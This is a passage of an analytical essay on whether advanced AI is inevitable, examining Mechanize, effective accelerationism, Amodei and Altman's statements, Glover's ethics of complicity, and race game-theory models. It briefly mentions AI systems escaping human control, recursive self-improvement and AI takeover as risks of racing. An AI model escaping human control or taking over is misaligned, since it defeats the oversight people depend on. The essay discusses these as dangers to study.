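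Drago notices the narrowing and calls the result unfalsifiable. If people forgo a technology, Barnett and colleagues can always reply that its advantages must not have been decisive. This charge is about half right, because one can often judge how useful a technology would be before knowing whether people will refuse it. Cloning, for example, offers no quick advantage because a cloned child takes some twenty years to grow up. The open-ended timescale is a bigger problem. If governments kept a decisive technology from being built for thirty years, Barnett and colleagues could again call that a single generation. To make the thesis testable, they would have to name a period, such as fifty years. It would then be refuted if governments held back even one technology for that long despite expert agreement that it would bring a quick and overwhelming advantage.

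They then argue that full automation is inevitable because a machine can in principle do any task, and one that replaces a worker will in the long run outcompete one that only helps. Their example is cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago thinks tools that assist people might stay competitive for longer. Far more people would buy such tools than there are companies looking to automate, so their makers would get more feedback and improve faster, as solar panel makers did. He concedes that both futures are speculative.

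The room-cleaning argument is reasonable as economics, but it compares two products that people are free to sell. It counters the hope that the market will prefer tools to robots, but has no bearing on a proposal for a law. It also has little to do with the tech tree. By this stage the argument rests on profit and on the claim that a nation that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind the others.

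Their last thesis is that full automation is desirable, and the practical conclusion depends on it. Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay automation, so they need to explain why people shouldn't. They argue that it would bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago answers with Barnett's own forecast from earlier in 2025, which put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. The founders reply elsewhere that governments already redistribute income on a large scale and would go on doing so. Perhaps they would, but someone who thought full automation must come eventually, and did not trust governments to share the proceeds, would have strong reason to delay it for as long as possible.

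### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", appeals to physics more directly. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur. The movement's tone mixes joking with sincere belief. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Jezos wrote that its members were building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

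The reasoning behind this is set out by Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. On their reading, such matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns more of it into entropy, which is roughly energy spread out in a form that nothing can use. They then argue as follows:

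1. Living things capture energy well, and copies of them capture more, so life spreads.
2. Intelligence helps living things to find resources, so it spreads in turn.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them use these best.
4. Higher forms of intelligence will give such organisms a further advantage, and so will be "statistically favored".

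The movement's aim, they write, is to follow the "will of the universe".

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't imply that anyone will build a superintelligence on this planet in this century. Thermodynamics determines the direction of a process but not its speed. Burning a book would release energy and raise entropy, but the book can sit on a shelf for four hundred years until somebody sets it alight. A statistical tendency across the universe also allows for many exceptions, and as far as anyone knows, most planets have no life.

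It is also hard to say what would refute the thermodynamic theory. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that lasted a thousand years would break no law of physics, so the theory makes no prediction about AI on Earth. The slogan "accelerate or die" is a more testable version. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* quotes it as the movement's account of the choice before humanity. Read literally, the slogan is a claim about competition, close to Dafoe's mechanism, in which groups that decline a useful technology lose out to groups that adopt it. A society that held back from advanced AI and went on prospering would count against it. But this version relies on competition and doesn't need thermodynamics.

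The fact that the universe tends toward an outcome also doesn't mean that anyone should help bring it about. A commenter on the notes by Jezos and bayeslord imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Nobody would accept that reason from a doctor, even if the biology were correct.

Jezos and bayeslord write as though people can influence the process. They complain that over-regulation slows progress, and they warn against trying to keep humanity as it is. The movement's manifesto, which Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, contains the stronger claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". The two texts are consistent only if people can slow the engine but not stop it, which is also the position Mechanize reached.

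### The value of the prize

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has warned for years about the dangers of the technology his company builds. In January 2026, he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Near the end, he wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

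He gives nearly every available reason in one paragraph. He says the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. In his view, its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people first controlled fire. He adds that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

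The remark about the transistor is a claim about discovery, and like Vinge's forecast of a singularity, it sets no date. Engineers at Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, so if the remark is right, advanced AI has been inevitable for more than seventy years without arriving, and it could presumably have taken another fifty. The simplicity of the recipe doesn't help much either, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make these or the machines that produce them.

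Amodei's policy depends on that scarcity. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would hold them back by a few years, and to use the time gained to build AI more carefully. He calls this "a slight moderation" and adds in a note that he doesn't think more than a few years is possible, since those countries would eventually make their own chips. Even if he is right about that limit, it follows that a few governments can slow a large part of the world's AI development against the will of the people doing it. It is then hard to see what, other than unwillingness, would stop the same governments from slowing their own companies for a similar period.

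Amodei thinks they won't want to because of the money. In a footnote he estimates that human labour across the economy is worth about $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied AI labour at a fifth of the human price and won a quarter of the market would take in $3 trillion a year. Spending on data centres already accounts for a substantial part of American growth, so politicians are reluctant to regulate the companies, and the companies are reluctant to criticise the politicians. Amodei calls this "the trap". He writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that people will find it very hard to restrain it at all. As evidence, he says that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures that Anthropic asked for.

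This is probably the most persuasive of the economic arguments, because it explains how the value of AI turns into political resistance. But it is still a political forecast, like Senator Blumenthal's about a pause. Value alone does not determine what people will allow. A healthy kidney is worth a great deal to someone whose own have failed, but nearly every country forbids its sale, and the black market is small compared with what an open one would be. The profits Amodei describes likewise depend on a company being free to sell its product openly and to build data centres the size of small towns.

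If a government imposed a costly restraint on profitable AI and kept it in place, that would refute the strong form of the argument. So far there are only small examples. Amodei himself welcomes the first laws that require AI companies to disclose more about their models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models, out of concern that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban lasted a couple of weeks. It is weak evidence about whether a government would give up trillions of dollars for a decade, but it shows that a government can ban a valuable model.

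Amodei treats powerful AI as certain to arrive, but its effects as still open. He writes that whether humanity survives the test AI poses will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". He rejects the belief that doom is inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling. He doesn't ask whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling, though a legislator who reads that slowing it is untenable has a good reason not to try. By September 2026, however, he was asking for a coordinated slowdown.

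### Rivals

The clearest early statement of the argument from rivalry is in a private email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit for the world's benefit, whose staff would receive pay like that of a start-up. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court file. OpenAI, which the two men founded together, was announced that December, according to its timeline.

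Altman gives no grounds for his "almost definitely not", and other parts of the email don't fit it well. He thought he could recruit many of "the top ~50" researchers. It might have been possible to slow a field that depended so heavily on so few people, although others would no doubt have learned to do the work in time. He also promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", which suggests he expected governments to have some influence over what happened.

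He cared about who got there first, and this remained a worry inside OpenAI. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to Musk and Altman that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and said that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI could lead to the same result. Anyone who worries about this must think the effects of AGI depend on who builds it.

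President Trump put the rivalry between countries more bluntly in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, when he refused calls from several AI companies for a slowdown. Garekar reports that he framed the choice as one of beating China. His remark is about what is at stake and leaves open whether anyone will build advanced AI, so it works as an argument against slowing down only if the listener assumes that China will keep going. When the head of a company says that others will build AI regardless, the others include domestic competitors, whom a law could stop. Trump could ask Congress for such a law, so when he makes the argument, the others can only be developers abroad.

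The rivalry argument is easier to refute than the argument from discovery, at least in principle, because it rests on a claim about what particular rivals would do. Amodei says he cannot see how democracies could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of the technology and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". That reason would no longer hold if China agreed to stop on condition that America did, and each could check on the other. It would also be weaker if one side slowed down and the other turned out not to be racing. Neither result would change the mind of someone who relies on the tech tree, because they would expect a third country to build the technology eventually. Even if the rivals do keep going, it is a further question whether "someone else will build it" makes building unavoidable.

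### Reading belief from rhetoric

All of these statements except the emails were public, and people who run AI companies have reasons to make such statements whether or not they believe them. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett of Columbia University examined two earlier examples. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, in September 2024, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, the following month. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text's wording takes for granted, what it leaves out, and how both relate to the writer's position.

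Barkett finds four moves in both essays. First, the writer rejects the role of prophet but makes grand predictions anyway. Amodei says he is put off by leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan. Second, the writer presents AGI as the next step in a history already under way. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of research to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett is wrong to call this a passive construction, but the underlying point is good, because the phrase leaves out the people who decided to fund the research. Third, the writer admits to risks without letting them alter the optimistic conclusion. Fourth, the writer makes the company look indispensable by describing a future that only such a company could build, while keeping quiet about competitors, investors and revenue.

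OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and differ over risk, so one might have expected their leaders to write differently. Because their essays are similar, Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the companies' position, and not just from the two men's personalities. Barkett acknowledges that the study covers only two texts and has no comparison case, such as a similar company whose leader writes in another way. Imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. The study also has no evidence about how readers responded, so it cannot show that the essays made anyone think AGI inevitable.

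The evidence is also weaker for Amodei than for Altman. Altman's sequence of ages does imply that AGI was always the next stage. In the most explicit passage that Barkett quotes from Amodei, he says that humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI would help it arrive sooner. This claim is about political values, and someone could accept it while thinking that AI might never come. Amodei did call powerful AI inevitable outright in a January 2026 essay, but that essay fits Barkett's pattern less well in other respects, because most of it is about risks and Amodei writes openly about Anthropic's valuation and its lobbying. If the companies' position compels their leaders to write in a certain way, that pressure seems to have weakened for Amodei within about fifteen months.

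Explaining why people call AI inevitable doesn't settle whether they are right. An estate agent has an interest in telling buyers that prices will rise, and sometimes prices do rise. Barkett thinks it is true but incomplete to say that talk of inevitability serves to keep a company's valuation up. That motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it is weak grounds for concluding that the speaker is lying. In a private email in 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop AI, which suggests he believed it. However, he was also pitching a project to Musk, who was very rich, and the project looked more urgent if somebody was going to build AI anyway.

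### Recruiting for an inevitable outcome

The founders of Mechanize end their essay with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." The page for Hsu's podcast interview with Verdon carries another, offering $300,000 to $500,000 a year for technical roles at the company. Drago thinks this reveals a motive for the claim of inevitability. He argues that very few people can advance the field, so companies that want to automate everything need to win them over, and engineers are easier to win over if they think the result will come regardless and nobody can blame them for it. He compares Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring one about, and Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but preached constantly. Drago suggests that they would not have needed to act if they had really been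 certain.

This fails as a charge of inconsistency. Chrysippus's sick man may be fated to recover as a result of calling a doctor, and Calvinists have long given a similar answer, that God saves people partly through sermons. Marx gave a different answer in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. Barnett and colleagues argue much as Marx did. They say openly that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. If automation will bring cures for fatal diseases, bringing it forward by ten years would save many of the people who would otherwise die in those years, which is a good reason to hire engineers.

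Altman could also argue that it matters who builds AI. That argument is harder for Mechanize's founders to make, because they wrote that humanity will develop the same technologies in roughly the same order and "in roughly the same way". If they mean this, little depends on who does the work, and a recruit can change only the timing.

Both replies require a concession. If hiring engineers can bring the date forward, then engineers who refuse can push it back, and so can a law. Pause advocates also seem to think such decisions matter. When Besiroglu announced Mechanize, Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called him a traitor, which suggests she thought his decision made a difference. A developer who defends recruiting on grounds of timing has therefore given up the claim that nobody can delay AI, and the remaining disagreement with Elmore is about whether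 a delay would be good.

Effective accelerationists have more trouble with the objection. Jezos and bayeslord say that the movement wants to help speed up the growth of intelligence, which is consistent enough with calling that growth inevitable. But the investor Joe Lonsdale, who is sympathetic, presents e/acc as a cultural movement against pessimism about technology, because he thinks societies tend to work towards the stories they tell about themselves. He thinks this is why inspiring science fiction preceded the space age, and that gloomier fiction has since soured people on progress. If stories have that much influence, then enough gloomy ones could outweigh the thermodynamic bias of the universe and hold AI back for a long time.

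Mechanize's appeal to timing is also hard to reconcile with its evidence from history. When several inventors make the same discovery at about the same time, none of them can have hastened it by much. If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would still have had his process in 1886, because Héroult was working on it in France. Many engineers together could change the timing more than one could, and a start-up may move faster than its rivals for a while. But an individual engineer who accepts Mechanize's account of invention should expect to have very little effect on the date, and might do better to choose a job for other reasons, such as salary.

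## Does "someone else will build it" make building unavoidable?

The factual premise of the race argument is that a rival would build the technology anyway, and about as soon. Its moral premise is that a company therefore does no harm, or even some good, by building it first. Neither premise implies that the company has to build anything. A man can refuse to enlist even if he knows the army will fill his place.

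The factual premise is harder to establish than it sounds. Amodei claimed that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", but even a short delay could matter. Suppose one of five leading companies closed, and the other four reached the same point three months later than they otherwise would have. If the technology is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, safety researchers could make good use of those three months. The rivals' version must also be at least as dangerous as the company's own, or the company has made matters worse by going first. And even if the other companies would replace any one of the five, there may be no one to replace all five if they closed together.

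### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral premise in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who has the chance to work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover thought this excuse was very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also noted that it would excuse working as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs.

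Glover distinguishes people who say they make very little difference from people who say they make none. Against the first group he tells a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again. Then they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, and that the pleasure of eating one bean "is below the discrimination threshold" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), meaning that it is too small to perceive. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, people should count each act as causing a hundredth of it.

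This is a good answer to an engineer or company that admits to making a dangerous technology arrive only slightly sooner. It doesn't answer someone whose rivals would fully make up for their absence, because then their work adds no harm to divide.

People often reply to that second kind of excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubted that this helps. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must include all the facts that affect the results, so the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*. The answer is that the same weapons would get made. Glover thought that leaving other people's behaviour out of the question could lead to disaster. A country facing armed rivals might reason that everyone would be better off if everyone disarmed, disarm alone, and be destroyed.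 This part of the paper supports AI developers, since it is sensible to consider what rivals will actually do.

Glover thinks it better to look at the side effects, since the scientist's choice has other results even if the weapons will exist either way. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have bothered to do. Accepting would make the weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle would make it a little less so and let him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

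A leading AI company has side effects on a much larger scale. It attracts investors to the field, shows competitors what is possible, and trains people who may leave to start competitors of their own, as Anthropic's founders did after working at OpenAI. Even if a rival would have built the same system, the company cannot ignore these effects. Kagan (2011) observes that consequentialism condemns an act whose results are bad overall, so a company that defends its actions by their results has to count all of them.

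Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it as slowly as he can without getting sacked. This would hinder the weapons programme, but Glover worries that a man who deceives his employer every day will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. People who join AI companies to make them more careful are only partly comparable, because most of them say openly why they are there.

Glover admits that side effects don't always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do best to accept. Many people would still say he should refuse, because it matters that *he* would be making the weapons. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person will not help lies rule the world, even if they rule it anyway.

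The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended a similar view with a story about a traveller in South America who comes upon soldiers preparing to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if he shoots the other one himself. Williams said only that it was not obvious the traveller should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover thought that someone who refused in order to protect his own integrity would value it too highly, given that nineteen more people would die. He also thought we can admire a person for being unable to shoot and still think the decision wrong.

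AI companies that say they are doing good by building first are in a sense claiming to be in the traveller's position. But the soldiers have made the traveller an offer, and he knows what he will get in return. No AI company has promised to stop if a more responsible one builds advanced AI first. A company that builds for the sake of safety must therefore show that it will reduce the danger from its rivals, not just add another dangerous project to theirs.

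### Two labs and a prisoner's dilemma

Whether a lab should expect its rivals to build depends partly on what they expect it to do. In a simple game that illustrates this, two labs must each decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. The invented figures below show how much each lab values each outcome, with lab A's value first.

| | **Lab B pauses** | **Lab B races** |
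|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If lab B races, lab A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Lab A therefore does better by racing, whatever lab B does, and lab B is in the same position. The result is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both paused.

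In this game, a lab would race even if it were sure that its rival would pause, because it would get 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. So a lab in a prisoner's dilemma that says it is racing only because someone else will is leaving out part of its motive.

Trust alone would not get the two labs out of the dilemma, but a penalty could. If a government fined any lab that raced, and the fine reduced that lab's payoff by more than 1, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other lab did.

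Now suppose that racing carries a chance *r* of leaving both labs with nothing. A lab that races alone can expect 5 × (1 − *r*), which is less than the 4 it would get if both paused whenever *r* is above 0.2. Above that level, a mutual pause is stable because neither lab gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to race still gains a little by racing too. A game in which the players do best by cooperating, but only if each can count on the other, is called an assurance game or stag hunt.

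In an assurance game, each lab has to estimate the chance *p* that its rival will pause. If the risk *r* is 0.4, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 0.6 × (5*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 2.4*p*. Pausing is therefore the better choice once *p* is above 3/8. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk.

| **Chance of losing everything** | **Value of racing against a lab that pauses** | **Pausing pays if the rival's chance of pausing is above** |
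|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | Never |
| 25% | 3.75 | 75% |
| 40% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 2 | About 17% |

Two labs could agree on every payoff in the original table and still act differently because one put the danger at 10% and the other at 40%. They could also agree on the danger but disagree about whether to trust each other. The outcome depends on these estimates, which don't establish whether the technology is inevitable.

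*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The meeting was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one still. Participants disagreed about whether the decision to start this process was a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

They were also far from agreeing about the risk. Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. Members' suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they were imagining quite different outcomes. If so, nobody at the meeting could have estimated *r* reliably.

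### A catastrophe that everyone shares

The game above treats losing everything as no worse than losing the race, which is plainly too mild for human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a worse catastrophe would not make racing less attractive. If a catastrophe would hit every player no matter who caused it, the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each compares its options, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

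Part of this objection holds in the two-lab game. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each lab's payoff by 100, and lab B is certain to race. Lab A then faces the danger whether or not it races, and racing at least gives it a chance of gaining 1. So lab A races, and it would still race if the reduction were a million.

But the expected loss from a catastrophe cancels out of lab A's choice only if lab B will race anyway and lab A's racing adds no danger. If lab B pauses, lab A can avoid the danger altogether by pausing too. With a catastrophe that counts as a loss of 100, lab A would then prefer to pause even if racing carried a risk of only 1%. And if each lab that races adds its own separate 5% chance of the same catastrophe, lab A does better to stay out even when lab B is certain to race.

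Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model of two states trying to build superintelligence. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the two-lab game above, a 15% risk would leave the labs in a prisoner's dilemma. But Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival, and find that a moratorium can then be in each state's own interest. The moratorium is easier to keep if winning would bring a smaller advantage over the loser, or if neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

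They find two situations in which a pause could fail. When the states are almost level, each is most tempted to cut corners, and both may race even though they know it will probably end badly. When one state is well ahead, it may be frightened enough to pause, but the other may keep going because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence that the public would support a pause, but weaker evidence about what governments would do, because the people who decide whether a country races may estimate the danger differently from its voters.

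### Racing with fewer precautions

Companies can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
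3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

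Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

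The results also depend on what the teams know. When µ is 1, a team could gain as much by dropping every precaution as the most capable team could gain from skill, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | **Nobody knows any team's capability** | **Each team knows only its own** | **Everyone knows everyone's** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
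| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

For a given number of teams, less enmity makes the race safer in every column. The teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. A leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions, and a team that knows it is weak may see no other way to win. Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

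These results weaken the argument for joining the race to make it safer. In the first case in the table, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A company might reply that it cares less about winning than the other teams, or that it is better at safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not model teams that differ in these ways, but the company would still need to show that its differences outweigh the effect of its entry on the other teams.

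The model cannot show that building AI is unavoidable, because it gives the teams no option to stop. One of them always builds it, and they choose only how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging, or agreeing to take more precautions than they would choose separately.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, including the likely winner's. The paper is mainly concerned with states. Its opponents assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or probably will. The paper accepts all four assumptions at first and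 argues that racing would still be a mistake.

Their first reason is that racing increases several dangers. They list AI systems that escape human control, malicious use by whoever controls AGI, preventive war by a country that fears losing, a series of disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second would have reason to fear a first strike and to keep its weapons ready to launch at short notice.

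They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as people expect. A country with much more advanced AI than its rivals might dominate them, but a narrow lead might not be enough. A narrow lead would also be hard to widen, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

They present their argument as a series of changes to a two-player game. The table gives the value of each outcome to a player.

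| **Stage of the argument** | **Neither races** | **Racing alone** | **Not racing when the other does** | **Both race** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters. Even so, their argument depends mostly on the last change. In the third game, racing is as good as holding back if the other player holds back, and better if the other player races, so a cautious player would still race. The argument succeeds only if cooperation is worth considerably more than the proponents of racing think. It may well be, since countries that cooperate could share safety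 research and lower the risk of war, but someone who distrusts China or America will dispute that.

One objection Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider is that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the work. They reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next arrives. They add that many of the dangers also call for laws and treaties, which take time to make, and that much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping when it is. These are good replies, although a race might also bring in more money for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, expect competitors to put most of their effort into making AI more powerful.

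A harder objection is that AI may soon begin to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Conitzer reports that AI companies are starting to pursue this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the leading country gains an advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that it is more likely to lose control if progress is very fast. This answer will persuade people who already think control is difficult, but a government that trusts its engineers to keep control will take the prospect of such fast progress as a reason to hurry.

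Another objection is that the rival will race anyway, so most of the dangers would exist whatever a country did, and holding back would only make the rival more likely to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. They give evidence that no race between countries had begun when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies gave away many leading models. They also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor investment showed that China was racing for AGI.

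This evidence is about governments, so companies may still have been racing one another. It is also dated. By September 2026, the American president was refusing a slowdown, arguing that America had to beat China. That is evidence of America's intentions but not of China's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country can influence whether its rival races. It could threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, but they are unsure about this because sabotage could lead to war, and because better algorithms would eventually let developers work without large data centres, which are easy to attack. They have more confidence in agreements with penalties and some means of verification. Their argument is convincing against a country that has not tried to reach such an agreement, but less so against one that has tried and failed.

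### How expecting a race can start one

In the two-lab game with a 40% risk, a lab does better by pausing if its rival is more than 37.5% likely to pause. If each lab puts that chance at 30%, both race, and each concludes that it was right about the other. If each puts it at 50%, both pause and are equally satisfied with their forecasts. The technology, payoffs and danger are the same in both cases.

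The belief in a race is self-fulfilling only in the assurance game. When the risk is 10%, the labs race whatever they expect of each other, so persuading them that their rival is trustworthy wouldn't stop them. Someone who thinks the belief is self-fulfilling should therefore also think that racing is dangerous enough for both sides to prefer a mutual pause.

Glover calls a self-reinforcing process of this kind a spiral. A spiral can go downwards, as when people abandon a currency because others have, or upwards, as when a small party wins more votes than expected and more people then think it worth supporting. The possibility of a spiral gives an individual researcher or company a further reason to refuse, because others may notice and revise their estimates. Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so a single refusal may well have no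 effect.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) finds the same circularity in an imagined case. A company called OpenMind is the first to come close to making digital copies of human brains, and it considers mistreating one of them, Emma, to avoid falling behind. The paper calls this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because if every company acted on it, they would create the competition each fears, which would weaken if they all ignored it. The paper adds that OpenMind, as the leader, has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous race. That seems reasonable, since a trailing company can say it is only responding to the leader. But a leader that slows down may be overtaken, as Roussel and colleagues warn.

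Politicians' expectations may matter more than companies', because politicians can change the rules for everyone. Leach sorted statements by senators and 21 witnesses at the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings into themes, and found that senators adopted several of the AI industry's assumptions. Altman told them that OpenAI could either give people time to get used to AI or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once, but he did not include the option of not building such a system. Nvidia's William Dally asked the senators to preserve America's lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

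Leach also found that claims became firmer as senators repeated them. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the "enormously productive uses" of AI.

Blumenthal's remark that he didn't expect a pause also came at the second hearing. Two of the witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter earlier in 2023 asking for a pause of at least six months. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted one. Because he chaired the subcommittee, he was partly forecasting what he and his colleagues would do. If enough senators decline to propose a pause because they are sure the others wouldn't support it, there will be no pause, even if most would have voted for one.

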